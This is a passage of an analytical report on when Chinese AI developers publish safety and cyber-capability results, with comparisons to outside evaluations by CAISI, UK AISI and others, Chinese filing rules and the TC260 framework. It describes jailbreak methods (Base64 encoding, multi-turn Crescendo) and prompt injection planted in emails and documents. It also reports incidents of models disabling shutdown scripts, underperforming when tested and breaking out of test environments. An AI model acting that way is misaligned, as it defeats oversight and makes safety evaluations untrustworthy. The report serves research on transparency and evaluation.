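DeepSeek later added much of the supplementary material to the paper's freely available preprint. The revision is dated 4 January 2026, 349 days after R1's release. The longest publication lag that Antipov reports from the SemiAnalysis article is also 349 days, but Antipov does not name the release, so the match could be a coincidence.

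If the release is R1, SemiAnalysis dated its results 109 days too late, perhaps because it looked at the preprint and missed the file attached to the journal article. Correcting the date would lower the maximum but leave the 42-day median unchanged, since the original figure of 349 days and the corrected figure of 240 are both above it.

A lag of 349 days would also suggest that SemiAnalysis did not count tests by outsiders, because several groups tested R1 within weeks of its release. On 31 January 2025, 11 days after the release, Cisco researchers reported that R1 had failed to block any of the 50 HarmBench requests they tried with an automated jailbreak. The security firms Adversa AI and Chatterbox Labs also found serious weaknesses.

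### Kimi K2

Moonshot took much less time with Kimi K2, an open-weight model that it released on 11 July 2025. It posted the technical report, which included a section on safety, as a preprint 17 days later, on 28 July.

Moonshot tested K2 with Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates adversarial requests, in five categories: harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security. It sent some requests as plain questions and disguised others. For example, it encoded some in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. It also used a method called Crescendo, which starts with an innocent conversation and moves towards the harmful request over several turns.

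Moonshot ran the same tests on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Base64 made little difference to any model, while Crescendo generally lowered the share of tests they passed. Moonshot warned that the scores were partly subjective because people had reviewed the answers, and that some attacks had lost their meaning after several rounds of rewriting.

These tests were narrower than DeepSeek's, but Moonshot published the results at least seven months sooner after launch. Moonshot released K2's safety results with its other technical findings, so the delay was the time it took to post the report. DeepSeek had a report on R1 ready on launch day but left out the safety results. A rule requiring developers to publish safety results with their first technical report would have prevented R1's delay but not K2's.

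The press accounts do not say whether K2 is among the 16 releases with post-launch results. If it is, its lag is well below the median.

### Releases with no published result

SemiAnalysis found no safety documentation at launch for DeepSeek-V3.1 or for any model in the later V4 family. V3.1 is an especially clear case because DeepSeek already had a full set of safety tests, and results from rival models to compare with, when it released the model on 21 August 2025. Those tests were in the Nature paper, which the journal had accepted in July and published 27 days after V3.1's release. DeepSeek could presumably have run the same tests on V3.1, but it either did not run them or did not publish the results.

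DeepSeek handled safety results differently for three models released within nine months. It published a single safety score when it launched DeepSeek-V3, detailed results for R1 eight months after launch, and nothing when it launched V3.1. None of these releases reliably indicates what DeepSeek will publish next time.

V3.1 can answer at once or reason first, so it is at least partly a reasoning model, the group with the fastest recent progress. 93% of reasoning model releases have no published result. Results for an ordinary model are a poor substitute, as DeepSeek's own figures show. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, yet without the filter R1 scored 35.0 on HarmBench and V3 scored 67.0. Hiding the reasoning raised R1's score to 58.0, so much of the harmful material was in the reasoning R1 wrote out before its answer, where a test of final answers alone would have missed it.

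A developer can also publish some safety results but leave out a whole subject. CAISI, the US government centre, noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on agent security benchmarks for GLM-5.2. Agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and an attacker can try to hijack one by hiding instructions in material it reads. CAISI ran its own tests, hiding attacks in emails, calendar events and documents to try to make the model perform four malicious tasks. It chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model, task and hiding place, using separate trial cases to keep the final scores fair.

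SemiAnalysis's method would miss this kind of gap, because a safety result on any one subject is enough to count. A company that wants to let a model read its email would learn very little from a toxicity score.

### Disclosures since the cut-off

Neither China Economic Review nor Antipov reports a reply to the SemiAnalysis article from any of the nine developers. But two of the developers have launched major models since the article, and both discussed safety at launch.

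Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, 16 days after the article. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The launch post on Moonshot's Kimi blog presents the model's advances in coding, 3D modelling and financial research. But Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the post also has an unusually frank section on how Moonshot measured and then deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits.

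If that section gives figures for K3.1 Pro, they count as an at-launch result under SemiAnalysis's definition, and they concern a dangerous capability. Moonshot made the model available in its apps straight away and promised the weights by 4 November. Maier notes that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until the weights were out. As with GLM-5.3, hosted access or access for selected partners came first, and the weights followed about two weeks later.

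Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), the company removed material on exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works) and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) from the training data, so that the model would learn mainly defensive skills. Defenders also use all three skills, so the filtering may make Hy4 less useful to them.

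Tencent also said that it had tested the model. Internet UA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters coverage, reports that the company's specialists found no sign that Hy4 raised the risk of hacking and concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments much easier. The summary gives no figures for either conclusion. SemiAnalysis would count a release with only such statements as claiming an evaluation, not as reporting a safety result.

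The lack of safety figures is striking because Tencent's announcement gave precise results for other tests. Tencent reported that Hy4 gave false information in 7.2% of cases in internal tests, down from 12.95% for the preview version. It also reported that Hy4 scored 3.04 in a blind comparison judged by 213 financial professionals on 579 tasks, ahead of 2.97 for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017.

Tencent (2026) promised to release Hy4's weights and system cards "in the coming days", with a focus on cybersecurity and biological safety. It is unclear whether it has done so. If the card came out with the weights and contains specific results, the lag is some days counted from 4 November and zero counted from the release of the weights. Hy4 would also be only the second Tencent release with a safety result, since just one of the previous 133 had one.

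Neither launch is good evidence that the SemiAnalysis article changed anyone's behaviour. Tencent filtered the data during training, which probably began before the article appeared. A more likely cause is the series of AI-driven cyberattacks that Reuters mentions as background to the Hy4 release. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg opinion column, Thorbecke (2026) argues more broadly that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as secondary.

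Tencent's stated focus for the system cards leaves out loss of control, the third subject SemiAnalysis looked for in frontier releases. Yet the company says in the same announcement that Hy4 is entering the next stage of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, and that the model has already improved the training infrastructure for smaller models. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) offers a possible explanation in *Trump on superintelligence*. The blogger's impression is that Chinese AI companies are starting to take human-level general AI seriously, but not systems far beyond human ability, and that this probably affects which risks they worry about.

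## What outsiders can do with results at launch

Outsiders make many of their decisions about a new model in its first few weeks. Businesses decide whether to build on it, independent testers decide what to examine, and officials and journalists decide what to tell the public. Safety results can inform these decisions if the developer publishes them by launch day, but later results can only confirm or correct choices already made.

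Z.ai released GLM-5.2 two months before GLM-5.3 without reporting any results on its cyber capability. Several outside groups then measured that capability themselves.

### GLM-5.2's first month

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with its weights on 16 June 2026, according to CAISI (2026). (Cyber Security News gives 13 June, which would add three days to the delays below.) Z.ai called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed it roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai reported no results of its own for cyber capability or safeguards. Strong coding results suggest that a model will be fairly good at finding flaws in software, but they don't show how good it will be or whether it will help an attacker.

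The first outside results came about a week after launch. On 25 June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported evaluations by two firms, Graphistry and Semgrep. Semgrep tested whether models could find one kind of flaw, which lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier, such as an account number in a web address. The score combines how many of the real flaws a model finds with how many of its reports are correct. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, according to Cyber Security News, while Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored 32% to 37%. The result was useful to anyone who wanted to find such flaws, but it didn't show whether GLM-5.2 could use them in an attack.

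CAISI finished a much broader assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and published it on 17 July, 31 days after the release. The assessment included two cyber benchmarks. ExploitBench has 41 tasks that use flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and CTF-Archive is a set of hacking puzzles.

| Benchmark, score in % | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
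|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. CAISI ran the American models in the table with some safeguards switched off, so the scores compare the models' capabilities rather than what the public could get them to do.

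Two other groups reached similar conclusions. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and had it attack a simulated company network. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put GLM-5.2 four months behind the best closed models on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the network attack. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security research firm Irregular, found that the model did well on short technical tasks but completed none of the multi-stage attacks. It often got through the early stages but failed to build on them in the later ones.

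Z.ai published cyber scores for GLM-5.2 in August, as a comparison column in its GLM-5.3 results. It reported an ExploitBench score of 24.4 for GLM-5.2, close to CAISI's 21.4. If SemiAnalysis counted that column, GLM-5.2 has a result published about two months after launch.

### Companies choosing a model

A company usually compares several models, tries one or two and then builds a product around its choice. A safety result published at launch lets it rule out a model before it starts building, or budget for extra safeguards. It can still switch after a later result, but it must then repeat much of the work with another model.

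Many users chose GLM-5.2 quickly. By the end of June, *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, listed it among the ten most-used of the more than 400 models on OpenRouter. On 29 June, eWeek asked in *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) how much cybersecurity capability companies should trust in an open-weight model. The independent evidence it cited came from Semgrep and Graphistry. CAISI's results came out more than two weeks later.

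Some of the information those companies lacked was good news. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. A business that wanted a model to handle its email could have used that finding in June.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to write working exploits. A company offering the model to the public could not rely on its refusals to prevent this kind of misuse and would need its own monitoring.

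### Independent evaluators

Evaluators have limited time and computing power, so they need to know which tests a developer has already run. If the developer has published a good set of refusal tests, an evaluator can spot-check them and spend most of its time on, say, biological risks. Without published results, the evaluator has to run the basic tests first.

Published results also help evaluators check their test setup. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where a wrong setting could have made the model perform badly. To check for this, it repeated two science and mathematics tests for which Z.ai had published scores, and got matching results. It could not do the same for cyber capability because Z.ai had published no score for comparison.

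Test instructions also affect scores. On mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. In a cyber test, a similar drop would make a model look less dangerous than it is.

Finally, an evaluator can check whether a developer's results are representative. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks, two of them not fully public, and concluded that it was about eight months behind. These benchmarks measured general capability, but evaluators could check safety scores the same way if the developer published them.

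### Regulators

Regulators have more options before a developer posts a model's weights than afterwards. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to post the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, a week after launch, the British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Governments then had up to four days to warn the operators of vulnerable systems or ask Moonshot to delay posting the weights. Neither institute can order a Chinese company to hold back a model, but China's regulators may be able to.

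Knowledge of a model's capabilities has already affected policy. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes how the hacking ability of Claude Mythos led the White House to set up what amounts to an advance approval system. It also cites a Reuters report of 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Such restrictions would have little effect on an open-weight model unless regulators knew how capable it was before anyone abroad could download it.

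Governments also buy AI systems, and officials who evaluate models for purchase need results for the same reasons private buyers do. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, lists an agreement under which CAISI supports the evaluation of AI models during federal procurement.

### Journalists

News coverage tends to peak when a model comes out, so journalists often write about its risks before anyone has measured them properly. On 30 June, ChinaTechNews ran a headline about Chinese AI being "on par with Anthropic", but the article limited the comparison with Mythos to some bug-finding tests and said that GLM-5.2 trailed in other areas. Seventeen days later, CAISI reported one of those gaps as 21.4 to 57.2 on ExploitBench.

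Journalists had more results to report when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios could report the same day that the model was strong at finding known flaws but relatively weak at exploiting them. With a launch report, journalists can also see what is missing, such as refusal rates, and ask the company about it while its executives are giving interviews.

### Why delay costs more for open-weight models

If a late test finds a serious problem in a closed model, the developer can still add a filter, ban abusive users or withdraw the model. The delay may have allowed some harm, but the developer can protect everyone from then on. As UK AISI points out, a developer that posts a model's weights loses these options permanently. It can post a safer version, but people can keep running the original where nobody can monitor them.

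Outsiders who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, because training a model to refuse harmful requests is often easy to reverse. UK AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some tasks, but a few retries were enough to get past the refusals.

Refusal rates are useful to an honest company that will run the model as supplied, but for the risk from determined attackers, a dangerous-capability evaluation is more important to have before the weights are released. If it shows that the model could do serious harm, the developer can still delay the weights or withhold them, whereas after release the same finding can only help people defend themselves.

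Defenders can find it hard to know when to act. UK AISI argues that the gap between closed and open-weight models gives them time to prepare for capabilities that will soon be available without safeguards. For the capabilities of early 2026, that time ended when Z.ai posted GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, but CAISI did not publish its measurements for another month.

GLM-5.3's launch scores came out about two weeks before its weights. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models with advanced cyber skills. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so Brockman had a stake in the matter, but his warning came while Z.ai could still have changed its plans.

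### Forty-two days in the life of a flagship

Late results come a median of 42 days after launch, which is a large part of the time before a developer releases its next major model.

| Model and launch date | Successor and launch date | Days between | 42 days as a share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.3, 14 August 2026 | 59 | 71% |
| Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 87 | 48% |
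| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 24 October 2026 | 100 | 42% |

(The date for Kimi K2.6 comes from matthewdwhite, in *Eight Days in China*, a travel report on Chinese AI labs.)

If Z.ai had published safety results for GLM-5.2 after 42 days, they would have come out on 28 July, 17 days before it announced GLM-5.3. Anyone who wanted the company's newest model would have had no safety results for most of the time that model was GLM-5.2. DeepSeek-R1's peer-reviewed results came out 240 days after launch, longer than any two of these intervals combined.

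Late results still have some value for people who keep using an older model, but they mainly help those users manage a choice they have already made.

### Whether outside evaluation can replace developers' results

Government institutes and private firms have tested several prominent Chinese models, usually within a few months of release.

| Model | Outside evaluator | Results published | Days after launch |
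|---|---|---|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | CAISI | 30 September 2025 | 253 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | CAISI | 30 September 2025 | 40 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 23 July 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | 17 September 2026 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | 29 October 2026 | 76 |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October 2026 | 77 |

(The date for Irregular is that of the press report.)

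CAISI has become faster, and its latest assessments took less time than the 42-day median for late results. It has also given users some of the safety information that developers left out. DeepSeek had published no safety results for V3.1, but CAISI's September 2025 report compared that model, R1 and R1's May update, R1-0528, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

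The Kimi K3 assessment shows how much evaluators can learn in a week. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the same comparison. K3 never gained the ability to run any code it liked on the target, which the most capable models managed on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. It got through 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. (The institutes updated the page on 12 August, so some of these figures may be later than the original report.)

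Outside evaluators can rarely finish before launch, because most of them get the model when everyone else does. They may have to choose between testing early and testing thoroughly. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber capability on a single benchmark. If they had waited for the weights, they could have run the model on their own servers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then anyone else could have done so too. Developers could solve this by giving evaluators early access. Otherwise, only the developers can test a model fully before its release.

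Outsiders also test few models and cover few subjects. CAISI has tested only a handful of prominent models out of hundreds of Chinese releases. Its evaluation of V4 Pro had no safeguard tests, its biological tests of GLM-5.2 did not measure capability, and the K3 assessment covered only cyber risks. The closest finding on loss of control comes from Irregular. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's tests and completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once.

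Evaluators in China could cover more. Concordia AI staff contributed to a technical report on more than 20 models in seven areas of risk, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Chinese AI*. But outside projects depend on continued funding and interest, and ChinAI's *Abandoned?* calls the follow-through on three Chinese safety benchmarks after their launch disappointing.

The main advantage of outside tests is their independence, but evaluators can have their own interests. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the 2025 DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and CAISI committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance so that it could not pick the least flattering ones. Still, the possible conflict of interest is a good reason to want results from more than one source.

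The two kinds of result are most useful together. At launch, Z.ai reported ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3 that were a little over twice those of GLM-5.2. Eleven weeks later, Japan's institute also found the new model more than twice as capable at developing exploits, 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's figures let people act on the claim much earlier, and the Japanese evaluation then gave them more reason to believe it.

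### The case for waiting

Developers have some good reasons to publish later. Thorough tests take time. CAISI, for example, needed 22 days to assess GLM-5.2 and another nine to publish. A rushed test can also give false reassurance, because testers may not have found the best way to get a dangerous answer out of the model. Peer review can improve results too, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, by making a company answer questions it would not have chosen. However, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some models can recognize a test and behave differently. This weakens any result, whenever it is published.

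A developer may also want to fix a weakness before attackers learn about it. If testers find a jailbreak that works on nearly every request, publishing the exact wording at launch would help people misuse the model. Publishing details of an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, or a biological procedure the model explained correctly, would also help people cause harm.

These are stronger reasons for leaving out details than for withholding all results. A developer can publish the share of harmful requests that succeeded without publishing the requests themselves, or say how many flaws a model exploited without explaining how. It may be sensible to delay results briefly while repairing a safeguard on a closed model, but a developer that needs time with an open-weight model should delay the weights as well.

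### A short report first

A developer can also publish a short report at launch and a fuller one later. The short report would give the exact model version, the tests and their scores, and whether the safeguards were on. It would also list the important risks the developer had not yet tested. The later report could add results from more attempts, outside reviewers' comments and, once they are safe to publish, details of weaknesses the developer has fixed.

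UK AISI and CAISI did something similar with Kimi K3, publishing preliminary results within a week and updating them 20 days later. They said which parts were uncertain, so readers could use the early figures without treating them as final. A developer should be able to publish a short report even sooner, because it has the model before launch and has often run some safety tests by then.

A company could still publish its most flattering scores at launch and never produce the fuller report, or readers could mistake a few narrow tests for a complete assessment. Listing the missing tests and giving a date for the next report would reduce both risks, because outsiders could see what the company had yet to publish. If the missing tests concern serious misuse, the developer can offer the model on its own service first and post the weights only after publishing those results.

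## Safety tests that Chinese rules require but do not publish

SemiAnalysis found nothing public about safety testing for 813 of the 857 releases, but China Economic Review points out that the companies could have tested those models privately. In many cases they probably had to, because a company normally has to assess a chatbot's safety and report the results to the government before opening the chatbot to the public in China. The company does not have to publish the report.

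Suppose the developer of Example-32B builds a chatbot on the model. It runs the required tests in March, sends the results to the regulator in April and launches the chatbot in June. If the company publishes none of the results, SemiAnalysis will still find no disclosure.

### The filing procedure

The requirement dates from July 2023, when several Chinese ministries issued rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public. The rules cover legal compliance, social ethics, accuracy and privacy, and set penalties for violations, according to the entry *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) in AGORA's database of AI laws.

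Article 17 requires a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, a description broad enough to cover most public chatbots. Chinese uses the same word for "safety" and "security", so translations differ. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, calls the assessment a pivotal step in bringing a product to market.

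The current standard for these assessments is GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued it jointly with China's standards agency, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. It has chapters on training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. One appendix lists the main risks in training data and generated content, and another sets out assessment methods over about 13 pages.

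According to an earlier technical document, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, providers had to carry out the assessment when they filed and submit a report on it. The document focused mainly on 29 types of "illegal and unhealthy information", ranging from incitement against the state to discrimination and violations of privacy. Much of the testing is therefore behavioural, with assessors asking the model questions that might elicit prohibited content and checking its answers.

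The standard also covers matters that testing a model's answers would not reveal, such as whether the developer had permission to use copyrighted works in training. The introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions how far the government can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. The letters GB/T mark the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but a company that needs to complete a filing has good reason to follow it.

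The assessment report goes to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. China also has a public registry of algorithms, and few countries have anything like it. In 2025, ChinAI highlighted an analysis by Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium, of the 3,739 generative AI tools listed there. An entry shows that a company has registered a tool but gives no test scores. Many of the tools come from companies outside SemiAnalysis's nine, and several can run on the same model, so the registry cannot show how many of the 857 releases went through an assessment.

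### Models released only as weights

The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude research and development, as well as business uses that do not directly serve the public. On a plain reading, a developer that only posts a model's weights is not providing such a service and does not have to file. Another company that uses those weights to build a public chatbot in China has to file for that chatbot.

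This probably leaves many of the 813 releases outside the procedure. Most of the nine developers also run public chatbots, so their flagship models have likely gone through an assessment as part of a service. A small variant available only for download may never have been assessed. The rules also don't protect a business in another country that downloads the weights and runs them itself.

Even when a developer offers the same model as a service and as downloadable weights, an assessment of the service may not apply to the weights. DeepSeek-R1, for example, did far better on HarmBench with the filter DeepSeek runs on its own service than without it. Testing only the filtered service would have missed most of the weakness in the version people download.

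### Content tests and dangerous capabilities

An assessor checking for prohibited content will pass a model that refuses to explain how to break into a power company's network. Only a dangerous-capability evaluation would show whether the model could carry out the break-in.

SemiAnalysis found that no binding Chinese rule bases duties on a model's training compute or capability. (EU law uses training compute to help decide which models carry extra duties.) Antipov writes in the article's summary that Chinese rules mainly cover applications, content and the behaviour of AI agents, and that developers of frontier models face no mandatory check for dangerous capabilities. A public chatbot built on a modest model therefore goes through the same kind of assessment as one built on a frontier model.

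Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, gave a similar account in an interview that ChinAI summarized. Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It relies mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report promptly to the government. Officials might then learn about a dangerous capability from the developer, but only if the developer had looked for it.

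The unpublished tests could make up for some of the missing behavioural results, but probably for very few of the missing dangerous-capability evaluations. Companies may run such evaluations voluntarily and keep them private, but the filing procedure is not evidence that they do.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

Chinese officials do recognize these risks. On 14 September 2026, TC260, a national standards committee, published the third version of its AI safety framework at the opening of the country's annual cybersecurity week, following versions in 2024 and 2025. According to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice carried by the state news agency Xinhua, the committee prepared the new version under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, with help from research institutes and companies.

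TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond human control. It also warns that models may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorization, deceive evaluators or hide their real abilities.

TC260 supports the warning with incidents that the industry has reported. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and performed worse, or hid their actions, to get a more favourable result. Some broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to raise their scores. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and to trust safety evaluations.

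The section on cyber risks warns that people can now direct complex attacks in ordinary language, and that an agent might attack a system without being told to, to finish a legitimate task. The framework therefore discusses at some length both cyber risks and loss of control, two of the three subjects SemiAnalysis looked for in frontier releases.

TC260 also acknowledges that the makers of closed models design the safeguards alone, under rules that are not transparent, and that outsiders have difficulty auditing them. It warns that others can remove or weaken the safeguards in open models and that developers cannot repair every copy.

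The framework is not mandatory but gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies, according to the law scholar Wen Yuheng in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a repost of a Chinese television interview. Wen also expects companies that follow it to earn more trust from users. A regulator could therefore use the framework to press a developer for better tests, but a developer would not break the law merely by ignoring it.

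TC260's framework proposes grading risks partly by how intelligent a system is. This is the closest it comes to a rule based on capability, but Antipov reports that the framework sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models. It came out one day before SemiAnalysis's cut-off, too late to have affected the releases in the count.

### Voluntary tests by a state institute

The voluntary tests that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) scheduled for June and July 2026 cover more than models. ChinAI lists tests of coding models, smartphones with AI features, platforms for developing models, and agents that automate security work. Some certificates may therefore go to products that SemiAnalysis would not count as releases.

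CAICT said it would publicize the results, but it has rarely named the models when releasing scores. In July 2025 it released safety ratings for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". CAICT kept most of the detailed results anonymous, so a company choosing a Qwen model generally could not tell whether that model was one of the two rated high risk.

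CAICT reported in November 2025 that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output tripled when testers tried to provoke it. CAICT did not name the model, so people running it could not tell from the report that the finding applied to them.

The same report includes at least one result for a named model. In a joint test with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. The result is specific enough to meet SemiAnalysis's definition, if results from outside testers count. But the report came out more than nine months after DeepSeek released R1.

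The 2026 tests are part of a safety benchmark that CAICT launched in April 2024 and has updated regularly. The original tests included questions about whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity, which are more relevant to loss of control than most content tests are. ChinAI found that the update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, though CAICT also assessed coding models that year. CAICT did not publicly link scores to particular companies.

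CAICT tests models on its own timetable. GLM-5.3, for example, came out in August, after the 2026 tests were due to end. A model could have CAICT results by launch only if its developer entered it before release and the institute published the results in time.

If CAICT certified Example-32B without publishing any figures, the public would know that the model had passed but not how many harmful requests it had answered. SemiAnalysis would presumably group the model with the ten releases for which it found a claim of evaluation but no results.

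### A new state-led benchmark

*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported on 13 July that a research centre under the industry ministry was recruiting companies and experts to help build another safety test. The centre argued that existing frameworks were inadequate and that companies needed a standardized way to test whether they complied with the rules.

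The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The centre plans to combine human review with automated stress tests, including fuzzing, in which software sends a system many unusual inputs to find failures. These tests should help it measure hallucination, data leaks and resistance to jailbreaks.

The plan lists 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the technical document for the filing procedure. This suggests that the benchmark may largely standardize content tests that companies already have to run. None of the benchmark's six subjects is a dangerous capability such as cyberattack or biological harm.

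The July notice was a call for partners, so it gave no results for any model. The benchmark could eventually make Chinese models much easier to compare, but only if the centre publishes scores with model names and versions.

### Oversight that outsiders cannot check

China's regulator sees required safety assessment reports that foreign researchers and customers do not, and it can act on them before a service opens. A developer with no published safety results may therefore have faced more official scrutiny than one that published a single toxicity score.

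Officials also check companies after they register. On 6 December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's police ministry published the results of nationwide inspections of registered AI models and services. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* that inspectors found problems with how more than 60% of the firms they visited obtained, labelled or used training data. More than 200 services also failed to meet cybersecurity requirements.

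The inspections are evidence that the state does more than collect paperwork. They also show that registration does not guarantee compliance, since training data is one of the main subjects of the standard. But the bureau did not say how many companies it inspected, so 60% could mean a dozen companies or several hundred. It also did not name them, so customers of the nine developers cannot tell whether their supplier was among those with problems.

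Outsiders have the same difficulty with the filing reports. They cannot see how hard the assessor's questions were, or whether the assessor tested the version the company released. They also don't know whether a good result shows that a model refuses to help with crimes or mainly that it avoids political subjects the government restricts. A foreign company might care much more about whether the model helps with crimes.

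The regulator has a good reason to keep the test questions private, because developers could train their models to pass them. It could still publish each model's name and version, the date of the assessment and the scores. If it did so by launch day, those models would have at-launch results under SemiAnalysis's definition, without the developers running new tests.

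## When American developers publish, and what US and EU law requires

In its coverage of the SemiAnalysis article, ПРАЙМ reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish dangerous-capability evaluations covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and that no major Chinese developer had done so for a frontier model. *研究公司称中国AI开发商只为一小部分模型公布安全测试结果* (2026), an account of the same Reuters report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, makes the more cautious claim that the American companies have published safety reports, system cards or model cards for some of their major frontier models.

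Lianhe Zaobao also reports that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable data for American developers, so the Chinese figures of 3.6% and 1.1% cannot show how much more often American companies publish.

### Why American flagships are the wrong comparison

The Chinese figure of 1.1% is based on a total that includes every size and snapshot of Qwen. American developers release variants too, so it would be misleading to compare that figure with a 100% based on finding system cards for a few famous American models.

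OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4.1 in three sizes in April 2025. SemiAnalysis's method would count these as three releases, none with a safety result at launch. A list of flagship models might leave out all three, because OpenAI said at the time that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

Google's open-weight Gemma models are even more like Qwen. Google released Gemma 3 in four sizes in March 2025. In the model card, it reported "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models in safety tests but gave no scores. Going by the card alone, all four models would fall into the category of evaluation claimed without figures.

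If variants were counted and dated by the same rules, the American share would probably still be higher than the Chinese one, but well below 100%.

### Release dates and system cards

The table gives the timing for one early-2026 flagship from each of the three American companies, followed by three well-known exceptions from 2025.

| Model | Release | First system card or safety scores | Days after release |
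|---|---|---|---:|
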